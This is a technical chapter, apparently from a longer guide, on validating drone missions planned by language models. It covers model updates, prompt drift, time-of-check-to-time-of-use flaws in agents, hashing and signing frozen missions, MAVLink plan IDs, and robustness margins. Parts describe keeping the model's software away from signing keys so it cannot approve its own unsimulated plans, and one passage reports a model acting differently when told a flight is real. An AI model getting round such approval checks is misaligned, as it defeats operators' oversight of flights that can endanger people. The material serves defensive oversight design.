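Everything so far assumes that the model stays the same, but an operator using a hosted model may have no way of knowing whether it has. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, lists unannounced model updates and replaced GPU software among the reasons that commercial services give varying results. The study ran the methods it was comparing on the same day, used fixed model versions where providers offered them, and repeated the work with an open model to avoid depending on a provider.

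Changing the model version can have large effects. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts a well-known early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Those figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that an update can make a model worse at a particular task, even if the provider considers the new version better overall.

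Providers also withdraw models. During Ramos Silva and Burke's drone study, a provider withdrew a generally available model, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro took its place in the tests. They note that the preview may also be revised or withdrawn, in which case other researchers could check the saved transcripts but might not be able to repeat the runs. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend including at least one locally hosted model in any test that people will want to rerun. An operator who has saved the plan, and not just the request, can still fly it after the model is withdrawn.

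The study also shows how much a flight can depend on the choice of model. In 110 simulated flights, 11 model configurations received the same request to hover for "about ten seconds". The median hover was 1.9 seconds for one model and 18.1 seconds for another. Every flight passed because the scoring checked the altitude and the landing but not how long the drone hovered. A mission that needs a ten-second hover to take a sharp photograph could therefore pass with either model but get a useful photograph only with the second.

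Some operators reach models through a broker, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. The broker may choose which company runs the model and at what numerical precision, so the kind of change that Yuan, Li and colleagues measured can occur without any change in the model's name. Availability can also change, so a request made at takeoff may get no answer. On one day in August 2026, a broker refused all nine of Ramos Silva and Burke's requests for a DeepSeek model. Six days later, they reached the model through the same broker and flew a real drone with it. The requests weren't set up in quite the same way, which may explain the refusals.

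A model stored on the operator's own computer avoids these problems, since no provider can update or remove it. However, in the same study, the small models that ran on a laptop could handle takeoff, hovering and landing but failed the multi-step missions.

### Inputs that change between the test and takeoff

Even a perfectly repeatable model can write a different plan if its prompt changes. Part of the prompt is supposed to change, because the operator wants the model to take into account a low battery or a crane that has gone up. The table shows four changes that could affect the mast mission, assuming that Tuesday's simulated flight started with a full battery, used 70% of it, and had no wind.

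| Change by Thursday | Effect if Tuesday's plan flies unchanged | What a new plan might do |
|---|---|---|
| The battery starts at 85% | The drone lands with 15%, below the 20% minimum | Take a shorter route |
| The takeoff point is 9 m lower | The circle is 9 m lower too, and can dip below the neighbouring roof | Fly the circle higher above the takeoff point |
| The wind is strong | The drone may stray more than 2 m and use more battery | Fly a wider circle |
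| An airspace notice lowers the ceiling to 25 m | The circle at 30 m breaks the new limit | Fly at 23 m, which leaves 1 m above the roof after 2 m of straying |

In all four cases, the tested plan can fail even if it is unchanged. Regenerating it is a reasonable response, but the new plan may have much smaller margins. In the airspace notice case, for example, the clearance over the roof falls from 8 m to 1 m.

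The launch point is easy to get wrong because many plans store heights relative to it. Ramos Silva and Burke found such errors in their own software. In one case, the reference height had changed because the autopilot resets it to the height where the aircraft last armed.

Sensor readings can also change the prompt when the drone and its surroundings haven't changed. In the same study, the software library's documentation defines battery level as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with ArduPilot the library returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%. A safety rule that acts when the reading falls below 0.25 would never trigger. Separately, the researchers' own software reported a made-up 10% for an uncalibrated battery, which influenced some models' refusals to fly.

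A plan can also differ because the prompt has changed. Ramos Silva and Burke compared the prompt recorded in each of 1,975 trials with the published text. The two matched character for character in 1,874 trials, and the other 101 prompts used the same templates with different values. On the day of the real flights, they kept the wording of one task fixed but adjusted the target altitude and pre-flight instructions to suit field conditions. These adjustments weren't careless, but each one gave the model a different input. An operator who intends to regenerate the plan at the launch site should save the full prompt from the test and use software to compare it with the new one before anyone relies on the test result.

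### Telling the model that the flight is real

Moving from simulator to aircraft almost inevitably changes how the model's instructions describe the vehicle. For the simulated flights, Ramos Silva and Burke told the model that the aircraft was a simulator. For the real flights, they replaced that statement with a paragraph saying that the vehicle was real, that safety software limited every command, and that a human pilot could take over by radio. They used a program to confirm that the rest of the instructions were identical. With the new paragraph, Claude Haiku 4.5 added a health check before takeoff that it had left out in the simulator.

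This single observation has several possible explanations. The model may have responded to the word "real", to the mention of safety software, or to the mention of a pilot. The real aircraft may have returned different sensor readings. The difference could also be chance, since the model ran at the provider's default temperature. To find out, an operator could run the same mission in the simulator 20 times with each version of the paragraph and count the runs that include the health check. If the check appeared in 18 runs with one version and 2 with the other, the wording would be the likely cause.

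An extra health check is probably a good thing. But a model that writes a more cautious plan might also set a lower speed. Flying the circle more slowly keeps the drone in the air longer and can use up the battery charge left over in the simulated flight, which would have tested the less cautious plan.

Storing the plan easily avoids this problem. The model writes the plan once, and the same file is run in the simulator and then on the aircraft, so the model's beliefs about the flight can't make the two plans differ. With live tool calls, the operator should use the same wording in simulation and in flight, such as "treat this aircraft as real", which is honest in both.

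### Time of check to time of use

Computer-security researchers have long studied a similar problem called *time of check to time of use*. A program checks something, such as a file, and then uses it without checking again. If the file changes in between, the program uses contents it never checked.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling a series of tools. An agent might find a free calendar slot and then try to book it after someone else has just taken it. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work, and judged that 56 could go wrong this way.

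They then tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced. Combining the check and the action into a single tool worked better, though its aim was only to shorten the delay between them, which fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in one set of tasks. With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing the weakness fell from 12% to 8%.

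The problem also occurs outside office tasks. Agents that operate web browsers can have it because a page can change between the agent's plan and its next click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found the problem in ten open-source agents of this kind.

Days may pass between the simulated flight that checks a drone's plan and the real flight that uses it, and both the plan and the world can change in that time. Keeping the plan in an unaltered file prevents changes to the plan but not to the world. Astu and colleagues make the same point about AeroEval. A passing result is evidence only for the mission and environment in the test, and someone still has to confirm that the test's assumptions hold when the real drone flies.

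An operator can't combine a simulated flight with takeoff in one action, but can combine the last few checks with takeoff. The software could read the battery, position and wind, compare them with the values used in the simulation, and arm the motors within the same second. This helps only if the readings are current. Ramos Silva and Burke report a remaining fault in their own server, which takes the launch position from the autopilot when it first connects, so the position is already out of date if the aircraft last armed somewhere else.

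### The choices at the launch pad

When conditions at the pad differ from those in the simulation, the operator can delay the flight or use one of the options in this table.

| Option | What the simulator has tested | What can still go wrong | Time needed at the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the old plan | This exact plan | Today's conditions are outside those in the test | Seconds, to check the conditions |
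| Choose from a tested set | Every plan in the set | No plan suits today's conditions, or the operator picks the wrong one | Seconds |
| Refill a tested template | The same sequence of actions with other values | A new value is wrong or outside the tested range | Seconds, plus a simulated flight if the values are new |
| Regenerate and simulate | The new plan | The judge accepts a bad plan, or conditions change during the wait | About 2 minutes to 2.4 hours for successful runs in AeroEval |

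Flying the old plan is the best choice if conditions still match. The operator can turn the simulation results into limits ahead of time. The mast mission uses 70% of a battery and the drone must land with at least 20%, so it needs at least 90% at takeoff. Simulating the plan at several wind speeds would give a similar limit for wind. If Thursday's conditions meet every limit, the operator has little reason to ask the model for a new plan.

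A set of tested plans covers more situations. For the mast, the operator might simulate circles with radii of 15 m and 20 m, and use the wider one on windy days. If the drone strays 5 m in the wind, the wider circle leaves 20 − 5 − 6 = 9 m of clearance from the keep-out cylinder, compared with 4 m for the smaller one. A language model can choose the plan. Its choice may vary between requests, but it can only return a plan that has already passed, and ordinary software can check that the plan passed in conditions like today's.

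A template is more flexible. It fixes the order of actions and lets only certain numbers change, such as the radius and height of the circle. This rules out many of the errors that a new program could contain, such as a missing return leg. But some values could still be unsafe, such as a radius of 8 m, which would leave no margin at the mast. The operator therefore needs either evidence that covers all permitted values or a new simulated flight with the chosen ones.

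Regenerating and simulating the plan is the most flexible option, but also the slowest. In Astu and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, successful runs took from about 115 seconds for search and track to 2.4 hours for radio-tower inspection, including the simulated flights. Without simulation, one round of writing and checking typically took 49 to 585 seconds, depending on the mission. Each round cost about three cents, so the constraint is time rather than money. Some radio-tower runs never produced an acceptable program, so an operator could spend hours at the site and still have no plan to fly.

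Newer models should shorten the wait, because they succeed more often on the first attempt. The process would then take little more than one round of writing and checking plus one simulated flight. Some delay will remain, though, and the conditions given in the prompt can change in that time. A wind reading taken 2.4 hours before takeoff is a poor guide to the wind at takeoff. It is better to simulate the new plan over a range of wind speeds and battery levels, and then take fresh readings just before arming.

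Flying a new plan without simulating it first would save time, but the flight would then rely on a single unchecked attempt. In AeroEval, single attempts succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 88% after checking and repair. If there is no time to simulate and none of the tested plans fits the conditions, postponing the flight is safer.

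## Freezing and hashing the validated mission

An operator who decides on Thursday to fly Tuesday's plan needs to know that the aircraft holds that plan. Freezing a mission means that no person or program may change it, before or during the flight, without a new check. This rule is easy to break by accident because the plan passes from the model's output to a file, then to ground software, and then over a radio link into the autopilot's memory, and any of these steps can alter it. A *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes, lets software detect such alterations.

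### A frozen plan on Mars

In December 2025, a NASA team used a language model to plan a route for the Perseverance rover, then simulated and corrected the route before sending it to the rover. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude chose using orbital photographs and terrain slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in the rover's own markup language, built the path from ten-metre segments, and then criticised and revised its own waypoints.

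Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drivers also changed the route slightly, dividing it more finely in a narrow corridor because ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so no one can steer the rover live from Earth.

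If the drivers made their edits after the last simulated run, the plan that went to Mars differed slightly from the validated one. Neither NASA JPL nor Anthropic explains whether the edited route was simulated again. For a drone, any edited plan, however sensible the edit, should be treated as a new plan that needs its own simulated flight.

The two drives are also weak evidence of how often Claude's routes are good. By the formula for straight passes, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, and people had corrected the route. The drives show that a team can use a model in a process where people finalize the plan before the vehicle moves. The rover could still deviate from the planned route, because its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints. NASA JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

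### The procedure for a drone

For a mission stored as a list of items, freezing can work like this:

1. Software converts the plan to a *canonical form*, a format in which each plan has only one possible sequence of bytes.
2. The operator simulates the plan in that form, and the software computes its hash.
3. If the plan passes, the software writes a *manifest*, a record that lists, with hashes, everything the result depended on. It also records the margins, the conditions under which the result applies, and an expiry date.
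4. The person or program responsible for approval signs the manifest.
5. At the site, ground software verifies the signature and uploads the mission.
6. The software reads the mission back from the aircraft, converts it to canonical form, and compares its hash with the one in the manifest.
7. If the hashes match and the site meets the stated conditions, the operator arms the aircraft.

SHA-256 is a common choice for the hash. It turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is strong evidence that the files are identical.

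Anyone who replaces the mission can also replace the hash stored beside it, so a hash alone doesn't show that anyone approved the plan. The approver therefore signs the manifest. The approver's software creates a *digital signature* with a private key, and the ground station verifies it with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. The software that connects the language model to the drone should not have access to the private key, because it could then regenerate the plan at takeoff and approve the result itself.

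A company that inspects masts with fifty drones can also use the manifest to confirm that they all hold the same mission, and to link each set of photographs to the plan the customer agreed to. This requires a permanent mission name as well as a hash, because the hash changes with every revision.

### Why the plan needs a canonical form

Two files can contain the same mission in different bytes. One program may write a height as "30" and another as "30.0", or they may list the same fields in a different order. The hashes then differ even though the aircraft would receive the same commands. If this happens often, operators will learn to ignore mismatches, including those caused by real changes to the mission.

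The format in which the autopilot receives the mission is a good basis for a canonical form. A MAVLink mission item stores latitude and longitude as whole numbers, in degrees multiplied by ten million, so a latitude of 69.69 degrees becomes 696900000. It stores the height and the first four parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits.

MAVLink uses integers for the coordinates because they are more precise here than 32-bit floating-point numbers. One integer step of latitude is about 1.1 cm on the ground. Near 69.69 degrees, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 85 cm apart, so rounding to them would use up part of the 7 m margin at the mast.

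Several details of the conversion affect the hash:

- **Rounding.** A latitude of 51.12345678 degrees becomes 511234568 if the software rounds and 511234567 if it cuts off the extra digits. The waypoint moves by a centimetre, but the hash is completely different. The canonical form therefore needs a fixed rounding rule.
- **Decimal fractions.** A height of 30 m fits exactly in the 32-bit format, but 30.1 m becomes about 30.10000038 m. Comparing that value with the "30.1" in the original file gives a false mismatch, so the software should convert the height before hashing.
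- **Missing values.** MAVLink allows the special value NaN ("not a number") in some fields to mean "use the default", such as the aircraft's current heading. Programs normally treat NaN as unequal to everything, including another NaN, and it has several possible byte patterns. The canonical form should allow only one of them.
- **Coordinate frames.** Each item also states how to interpret its coordinates. Some older frames are meant for unscaled degrees, but MAVLink warns that many systems assume scaling anyway. If software rounded 51.12345678 degrees to a whole degree, the waypoint would move nearly 14 km. It is safest to accept only the frames intended for integer coordinates.

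The canonical form should leave out fields that don't affect the plan, such as the aircraft's address and the flag for the item it is currently flying. This leaves 34 bytes per item, or 1,360 bytes for a 40-item mission. The operator should simulate the converted mission, so that mistakes in the conversion show up in the simulated flight.

### Reading the mission back from the aircraft

The ground station starts an upload by sending the number of items. The aircraft then requests the items one at a time, in order, and sends an acknowledgement after receiving the last one. If a reply doesn't arrive in time, the sender repeats its message. MAVLink's recommended timeouts are 250 milliseconds for an item and 1.5 seconds for most other replies, with at most five retries.

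The acknowledgement confirms that the transfer finished but doesn't contain the mission, so the ground station has to download the mission list to find out what the aircraft stored. The comparison should use the integers exactly as they arrive. If the software first converts them back to degrees, a scaling error could cancel out and make a wrongly placed waypoint look correct.

With PX4, which MAVLink lists as supporting mission upload and download as specified, the comparison should be simple. MAVLink describes several differences in ArduPilot that complicate it:

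- Item 0 contains the aircraft's home position, so it changes from one launch site to another.
- ArduPilot rounds some fields and limits others to the largest value it can store. The downloaded mission can therefore differ from the original after a successful upload.
- A failed upload can leave a mixture of the old mission and the new one. If last week's circle had a different radius, the aircraft could fly part of each.

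The software can leave item 0 out of the hash and compare the home position separately. It can handle rounding by accepting small differences, such as 1 cm in height, but somebody then has to choose a tolerance for every field.

A neater option is to upload the mission to ArduPilot's simulator first, read it back, and hash the downloaded version. The simulator runs the real autopilot code, so it should round the values the same way as the aircraft, and the simulated flight then tests the rounded values. If the aircraft returns a different mission, it may be running different firmware, which the operator should know about.

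### MAVLink's plan identifiers

Reading back a mission takes time and radio capacity, so MAVLink also has a faster way to notice changes. The aircraft can give an identifier (ID) to each of its three stored plans, which are the mission, the geofence and the *rally points* (alternative places to return to). In MAVLink's message definitions, each ID is a 32-bit number, and the aircraft reports it in three situations:

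| When | Message from the aircraft | Field with the ID |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of an upload | MISSION_ACK | opaque_id |
| At the start of a download | MISSION_COUNT | opaque_id |
| Continuously, about once a second | MISSION_CURRENT | mission_id, fence_id and rally_points_id |

The autopilot generates the ID, and MAVLink allows any method, such as a hash, a checksum or a pseudo-random number. The ID is called "opaque" because the ground station isn't supposed to interpret it. An ID of zero means either that no plan is loaded or that the autopilot doesn't support IDs, so operators need to check what their own aircraft sends.

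MAVLink's message definitions require the ID to change whenever the stored plan changes, but not to be unique worldwide. The protocol description sets a weaker standard, that the ground station should be unlikely to find a false match. A 32-bit ID can't rule out false matches, because there are far more possible missions than its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

These IDs are useful for detecting changes but can't prove that the aircraft holds the approved mission. The ground station can't calculate the right ID from the approved file unless it has the autopilot's method. Even then, the ID might be a simple checksum, which wouldn't reliably reveal deliberate changes. For services that need a checksum, MAVLink specifies CRC32, a 32-bit checksum that is good at catching accidental errors but not deliberate changes. Someone who moved a waypoint could restore the old checksum by choosing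 the values of four other bytes, perhaps in a parameter that the autopilot ignores.

The ground station reads the mission back once, confirms its hash, and notes the current ID. If the ID changes after that, something has uploaded a plan and the earlier comparison no longer applies. The new plan may be the same mission, because an autopilot that uses random IDs gives even an identical upload a new ID. Another read-back will show whether the mission has changed.

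The ground station should keep checking for mission changes after takeoff, because ArduPilot accepts a new mission while it is flying another and switches to it after completing the current waypoint. If the aircraft doesn't support mission IDs, the operator can only read the mission back just before arming and prevent other programs from uploading.

PX4 uses a similar system internally. Its *Mission (UORB message)* lists separate 32-bit IDs for the mission, the geofence and the safe points, and other parts of the autopilot reload a plan when its ID changes. Version 1.14 used 16-bit counters that went up with each change, but the current IDs had replaced them by version 1.15.

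### Signed messages and signed missions

MAVLink also has *message signing*, which is easy to mistake for a signature on the mission. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the sender adds 13 bytes to each packet, made up of a link number, a time stamp and a 48-bit signature. The signature is the first 48 bits of a SHA-256 hash:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + packet + link number + time stamp),

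where "+" means joining the bytes together. The ground station and the aircraft share the secret key. Somebody without it has about one chance in 281 trillion of guessing the signature on a given packet.

The two autopilots apply signing differently. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing in the version 1.18 beta is active on every link, including USB, once the operator stores a key on the SD card. Without a key, PX4 accepts all messages. It blocks key changes while the aircraft is armed. A few message types, such as collision warnings, never need a signature.

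ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* requires a valid signature for commands sent over the radio but not over USB, and it doesn't protect ports that use the older MAVLink 1. Neither autopilot encrypts the messages, so an eavesdropper can still read the mission.

The time stamps are meant to stop someone from recording a signed upload and resending it later, but this protection depends on the aircraft's clock. PX4 warns that most operators switch off the drone by pulling out the battery, so the stored time usually dates from when the key was set. After a restart, the aircraft might therefore accept an old recording until it gets the correct time.

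Message signing protects the radio link against outsiders, but anyone with the shared key can send any message. If the program that runs the language model has the key, it can upload a regenerated mission that nobody has simulated, and every packet will still have a valid signature.

Approving a mission requires signing the manifest itself. MAVLink's mission messages have no field for a signature, so the ground station or the drone's companion computer has to verify it. The check is only useful if it cannot be bypassed. For example, the operator could give the MAVLink key only to a small uploading program that refuses any mission without a signed manifest, so the language model's software would have to send its plans through that program.

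### What belongs in the manifest

A mission list only partly determines a flight, so the manifest also has to cover the settings and software used to carry out the list, and the simulated world in which the mission passed validation.

| Entry | What could go wrong if it changes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Geofence | A fence left over from another site interrupts the circle |
| Rally points | After losing its radio link, the drone heads for a place that nobody tested |
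| Autopilot parameters | The drone turns towards the next waypoint too early and cuts inside the circle |
| Firmware | The same command has a different effect |
| Generated program and its libraries | A library returns the battery level in another unit, and the low-battery rule never triggers |
| World and aircraft models | The operator can't tell whether the test included the new crane |
| Simulator version and settings | Nobody can repeat the test, or tell whether a known bug affected it |
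| Requirements and the judge's version | "Passed" may refer to an older, shorter list of requirements |

The geofence and rally points need their own read-backs because MAVLink transfers and stores them separately from the mission. In PX4 1.18, a drone set to return only to rally points can now take off without any, and it then returns to its home position instead. If the rally-point upload were missing, that drone could still arm, but it would go to a different place in an emergency.

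The same release also shows why the manifest should include firmware. Earlier versions had a setting that could make the drone continue into its mission after takeoff. Version 1.18 removed that setting, so the drone always holds its position once takeoff is complete. An operator who relied on the old setting would see the drone hover above the launch point, even though the mission file hadn't changed. PX4 advises starting the takeoff in mission mode instead.

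PX4 1.18 also makes the firmware entry easier to fill in. Each build automatically comes with a *software bill of materials*, a list of the source code used in it. A new test kit installs the firmware on a real flight controller, verifies its identity and can fly a complete simulated mission on that hardware. The kit produces a machine-readable report, which the operator could hash and add to the manifest.

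The simulator and the aircraft can't have identical parameters, because each real compass and accelerometer needs its own calibration. The manifest should list the parameters that must match, such as speed limits, return height and failsafe actions, and leave out the calibrations. PX4's parameter hash can't replace this list because it uses the CRC32 checksum.

For generated programs, the manifest should record the exact version of every library. If a file specifies "the latest version", the installed code can change between simulation and flight. The simplest method is to package the program with its libraries, simulate that package, and copy it to the drone without rebuilding it.

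The original prompt and the model's name are useful in the manifest for tracing a fault, but the plan claim doesn't depend on them.

### The same bytes, a different flight

Even when every hash matches, the aircraft can fly a different path from the simulated one. For example, suppose the mast mission starts from ground 12 m lower than in the simulation. The circle is still 30 m above the takeoff point, but the top of the roof is now 20 + 12 = 32 m above it. The drone therefore flies 2 m below the top of the roof, and could be 4 m below if it strays by 2 m. The drone stays well under the geofence's 50 m ceiling, so the geofence wouldn't prevent this.

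The mission's hash can't reveal this problem because the mission hasn't changed, but a separate check of the launch height can. On ArduPilot, the ground station can get that height from item 0 of the read-back. Storing heights above sea level would also avoid the problem, provided the autopilot knows its own height above sea level accurately. The home height isn't always settled by takeoff, and according to PX4, a mission's target height can jitter as the autopilot refines its estimate of the home altitude in flight.

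A ground station can also change the flight by telling the aircraft which mission item to fly next. MAVLink specifies that the aircraft then takes the shortest path to that item, skipping the items in between. The mission has 36 waypoints around the circle, ten degrees apart, so a jump of 18 waypoints would send the drone to the opposite side of the circle, straight through the mast.

For shorter jumps, the closest distance to the axis is 15 × cos(θ/2) metres, where θ is the angle between the two waypoints. The table allows for 2 m of straying.

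| Waypoints ahead | Angle | Closest distance to the axis, after straying | Outside the 6 m keep-out cylinder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 11.0 m | Yes |
| 11 | 110° | 6.6 m | Yes, by 0.6 m |
| 12 | 120° | 5.5 m | No |
| 18 | 180° | 0 m | No |

Skipping ahead to a later item doesn't change the stored mission, so the mission ID should stay the same. But the aircraft reports the number of the item it is flying, and software can raise an alarm if that number skips ahead. The pre-flight check should also confirm that the mission will start at its first item, because PX4 stores the current item separately from the mission ID.

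A mission can also include jumps, for example to repeat the circle. The autopilot counts the repeats, but MAVLink's older command for choosing an item doesn't reset that count, so the drone may fly fewer circles after a restart than it did in the test. The newer command has an option to reset the count.

A program that calls a language model in flight is harder to freeze. Suppose the program photographs the mast, asks a model whether there is rust, and flies the inspection path the model suggests. The program's hash covers the request but not the model's answer. Saving a copy of the model on the drone would help, but the photographs would still differ from flight to flight.

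The operator can freeze a mission that depends on a model's answers by restricting the model to a few possible answers. If it can only answer "rust" or "no rust", and each answer leads to a fixed path, the operator can simulate both paths. The model may still give the wrong answer, but the drone will fly a tested path either way. If the model can write new waypoints, the mission is no longer frozen, and the operator needs a way to limit or check changes after takeoff.

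The drone can also leave the mission. A pilot may take over with the control sticks, or a program may switch the autopilot to live guidance and send the drone to a point outside the plan. The mission stays in memory, and its hash and ID still match, but the drone isn't following it. MAVLink's status message has a field for whether the drone is in mission mode or has suspended the mission, so a log of that message can be used to find when the drone stopped flying the validated plan.

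Freezing the mission must not prevent a pilot from taking over, because a person who sees a hazard must be able to act on it. Programs don't need this exception, so the operator can block live guidance and jump commands from the language model's software while leaving the pilot's controls active.

### When the world has changed

The main argument against freezing is that a preserved plan can be wrong. If a crane has gone up beside the mast since Tuesday, the approved circle may run into it, while a plan written on Thursday could take the crane into account. A matching hash might make a collision more likely if the operator sees "verified" on the screen and stops looking for obstacles.

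A new plan would account for the crane only if the crane were in the model's prompt or camera images. Information that would let a model write a better plan would usually also let software or a person reject the frozen one. An operator who doesn't know about the crane isn't much better off with a new plan based on Tuesday's map.

Still, the hash contains no information about today's site, so the manifest also needs *preconditions*, which are limits that the site and the aircraft must meet before takeoff. For the mast mission they might be:

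| Precondition | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|
| The battery is at least 90% charged | The simulated flight used 70%, and the drone must land with 20% |
| The launch point is no more than 3 m lower than in the simulation | This leaves 5 m of the 8 m margin over the roof |
| The wind is no stronger than in the simulated flights | Nobody has tested the mission in stronger wind |
| The airspace ceiling is at least 32 m above the takeoff point | This was the drone's greatest height in the simulation |
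| The pilot sees no new obstacle inside the geofence | The simulator's map may be out of date |

All but the last of these limits are numbers that software can check in seconds. The last needs a person or a reliable sensor. Checking each limit separately doesn't account for their combined effect. For example, launching 3 m lower and straying further in the wind both reduce the drone's clearance from the roof. The operator should simulate the worst permitted combination, or set the individual limits tightly enough to allow for it.

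An expiry date limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Different parts of the manifest go out of date at different speeds. The map of a remote mast may stay accurate for months, but on a building site a crane can appear overnight. The manifest should expire as soon as any of its entries does. The operator can then update the map, simulate the same mission again, and sign a new manifest with the same plan hash, without the model having to write a new mission.

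Choosing the expiry date is partly guesswork, and it doesn't protect against a crane that appears an hour after the survey. But if the preconditions and dates are too strict, the drone will often stay on the ground. An operator who often has to cancel because of wind could simulate the mission in stronger winds and relax the limit if it passes.

Some conditions can fail after takeoff, so the plan also needs *abort rules*, such as returning to the launch point if the battery runs low or the wind rises above the limit. If the drone aborts on the far side of the mast, a straight return at 30 m would take it into the 40 m mast. A safer rule would first send it back along the circle to the near side, which adds at most 47 m to the flight. The operator has to simulate aborts too, and should start them from several points around the circle, with the lowest battery level at which the rule can trigger,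 because a successful mission doesn't include a return from the far side.

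## When evidence carries over to a slightly different plan

An operator who freezes a mission has to simulate it again after every change, however small. Suppose the pilot wants to reduce the radius of the mast circle from 15 m to 14 m to avoid a tree. The simulated flight stayed 7 m outside the keep-out cylinder, so moving 1 m closer to the mast seems unlikely to matter. The operator can use that margin to calculate how far a new plan may differ from the tested one before it needs its own simulation.

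### The robustness value of a flight

A pass doesn't show how close a flight came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals (quantities that change over time). Whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two units of time. Both signals meet this requirement, but the second barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail.

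They therefore replace the pass-or-fail result with a number, the *robustness value*, which is positive if the signal meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. They write requirements in metric temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Other researchers later adapted the value to signal temporal logic, a related language for measurements that vary continuously, such as a drone's position.

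The calculation starts with a region where the drone is supposed to be, such as everywhere outside the keep-out cylinder. The value at any moment is the drone's distance from the edge of that region. At 13 m from the mast's axis, the drone is 7 m outside the 6 m cylinder, so the value is 7 m. At 5 m from the axis, it would be −1 m. A few rules extend this to longer requirements:

| Requirement | Robustness value |
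|---|---|
| Be in a region | Distance to the region's edge, negative if the drone is outside the region |
| Not A | The value of A with the opposite sign |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A during the flight |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A during the flight |

For the simulated mast flight, "always stay outside the cylinder" has a value of 7 m, the roof requirement 8 m and the ceiling requirement 18 m. Together, the three have a value of 7 m, the smallest of the individual values. The battery requirement needs a separate value because 10 percentage points can't be compared with 7 m.

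The mission might also have to pass within 1 m of a point from which the camera can photograph a bracket. If the simulated flight comes within 0.4 m of that point, this "eventually" requirement has a value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 m. A new plan could stay well clear of the mast and still miss the photograph.

The rules sometimes give a value that is too low. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the requirement, but the rules give a value of 1. This error may lead the operator to run an unnecessary simulation, but it doesn't make an unsafe flight look safe. The value is exact for a flight that meets requirements built only from "and" and "always", such as the three distances at the mast.

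### Why nearby flights also pass

If a flight has a robustness value r above zero, any other flight that stays less than r away from it at every moment also meets the requirement.

One reason is that moving the drone changes its distance from a fixed boundary by no more than the length of the move. If the drone is 7 m outside the cylinder and moves 3 m in any direction, it is still at least 4 m outside. The other reason is that the rules in the table never magnify a change. If no number in a list changes by more than 3, then neither the smallest nor the largest can change by more than 3. Changing the sign makes no difference to the size of the change either. So if the two flights are never more than d apart, the new flight's value r′ satisfies

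r′ ≥ r − d,

which is above zero as long as d is less than r.

A simulator logs positions only at separate instants, so the operator must also allow for movement between them. Fainekos and Pappas do this by setting a limit on how far the signal can move between samples. A drone that flies at 3 m/s and logs its position ten times a second is never more than 0.15 m from a logged position, so the operator can subtract 0.15 m from the margin. If the drone logged its position only every two seconds, the operator would have to subtract 3 m.

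### How far the mast circle can move

The result compares two flights, but the operator usually has both plans and data from only one flight. To apply the result, the operator needs to know how closely each flight follows its commanded path.

The simulated flight strayed at most 2 m from its path. Suppose the new flight does the same, and the two commanded paths are never more than d apart. The flights themselves are then at most 2 + d + 2 metres apart. This has to be less than the 7 m margin, so

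d < 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 m.

By this method, the 14 m circle is acceptable, as is any other radius above 12 m and up to 15 m, provided the drone reaches each point around the mast at the same time as before.

The operator could also ignore the old flight and start from the planned radius. A drone that strays at most 2 m from a circle of radius R stays at least R − 2 m from the axis. It has to stay more than 6 m away, so any radius above 8 m is enough. The 15 m circle could therefore shrink by almost 7 m.

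Both calculations are correct, but comparing the flights counts the old flight's tracking error twice. The planned circle is 15 − 6 = 9 m outside the cylinder. The 7 m margin includes a 2 m deduction in case the old flight strayed towards the mast. The comparison then deducts another 2 m in case the old flight strayed away from the mast, and so further from the new path. The old flight can't have done both at once. The calculation from the radius deducts only the new flight's own error, which leaves 9 − 2 = 7 m.

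Starting from the radius is clearly better for a circle around a cylinder, but it requires knowing where the obstacles are. The comparison requires only the two commanded paths, the margin and the tracking errors, so it can be useful at a launch site where the software doesn't have the simulator's map.

In either case, the margin is zero at the limit, so an operator would normally stay well within it. A circle with a radius of 8.1 m would leave only 10 cm for simulator error.

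### Timing

The condition "at every moment" means that a delay counts as a difference even if the path is the same. Suppose the drone flies the circle at 3 m/s, and the new plan adds a one-second pause at the start. The drone is then nearly 3 m behind the old flight all the way round, which uses up almost the whole allowance. A two-second pause would put it about 6 m behind, so the comparison would no longer cover the new plan.

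The 14 m circle has the same problem. At 3 m/s, the drone would finish this shorter circle about two seconds early, so by the end it would be about 6 m ahead of the old flight. To keep the two flights together, it has to slow down to 2.8 m/s.

Flying the circle in the opposite direction is an extreme case. A quarter of the way round, the drone is 30 m from where it was in the tested flight, so the result doesn't apply. But it still follows the same circle, and if it strays by no more than 2 m, it stays just as far from the mast. A flight too far from the tested one for the result to apply may be either safe or unsafe.

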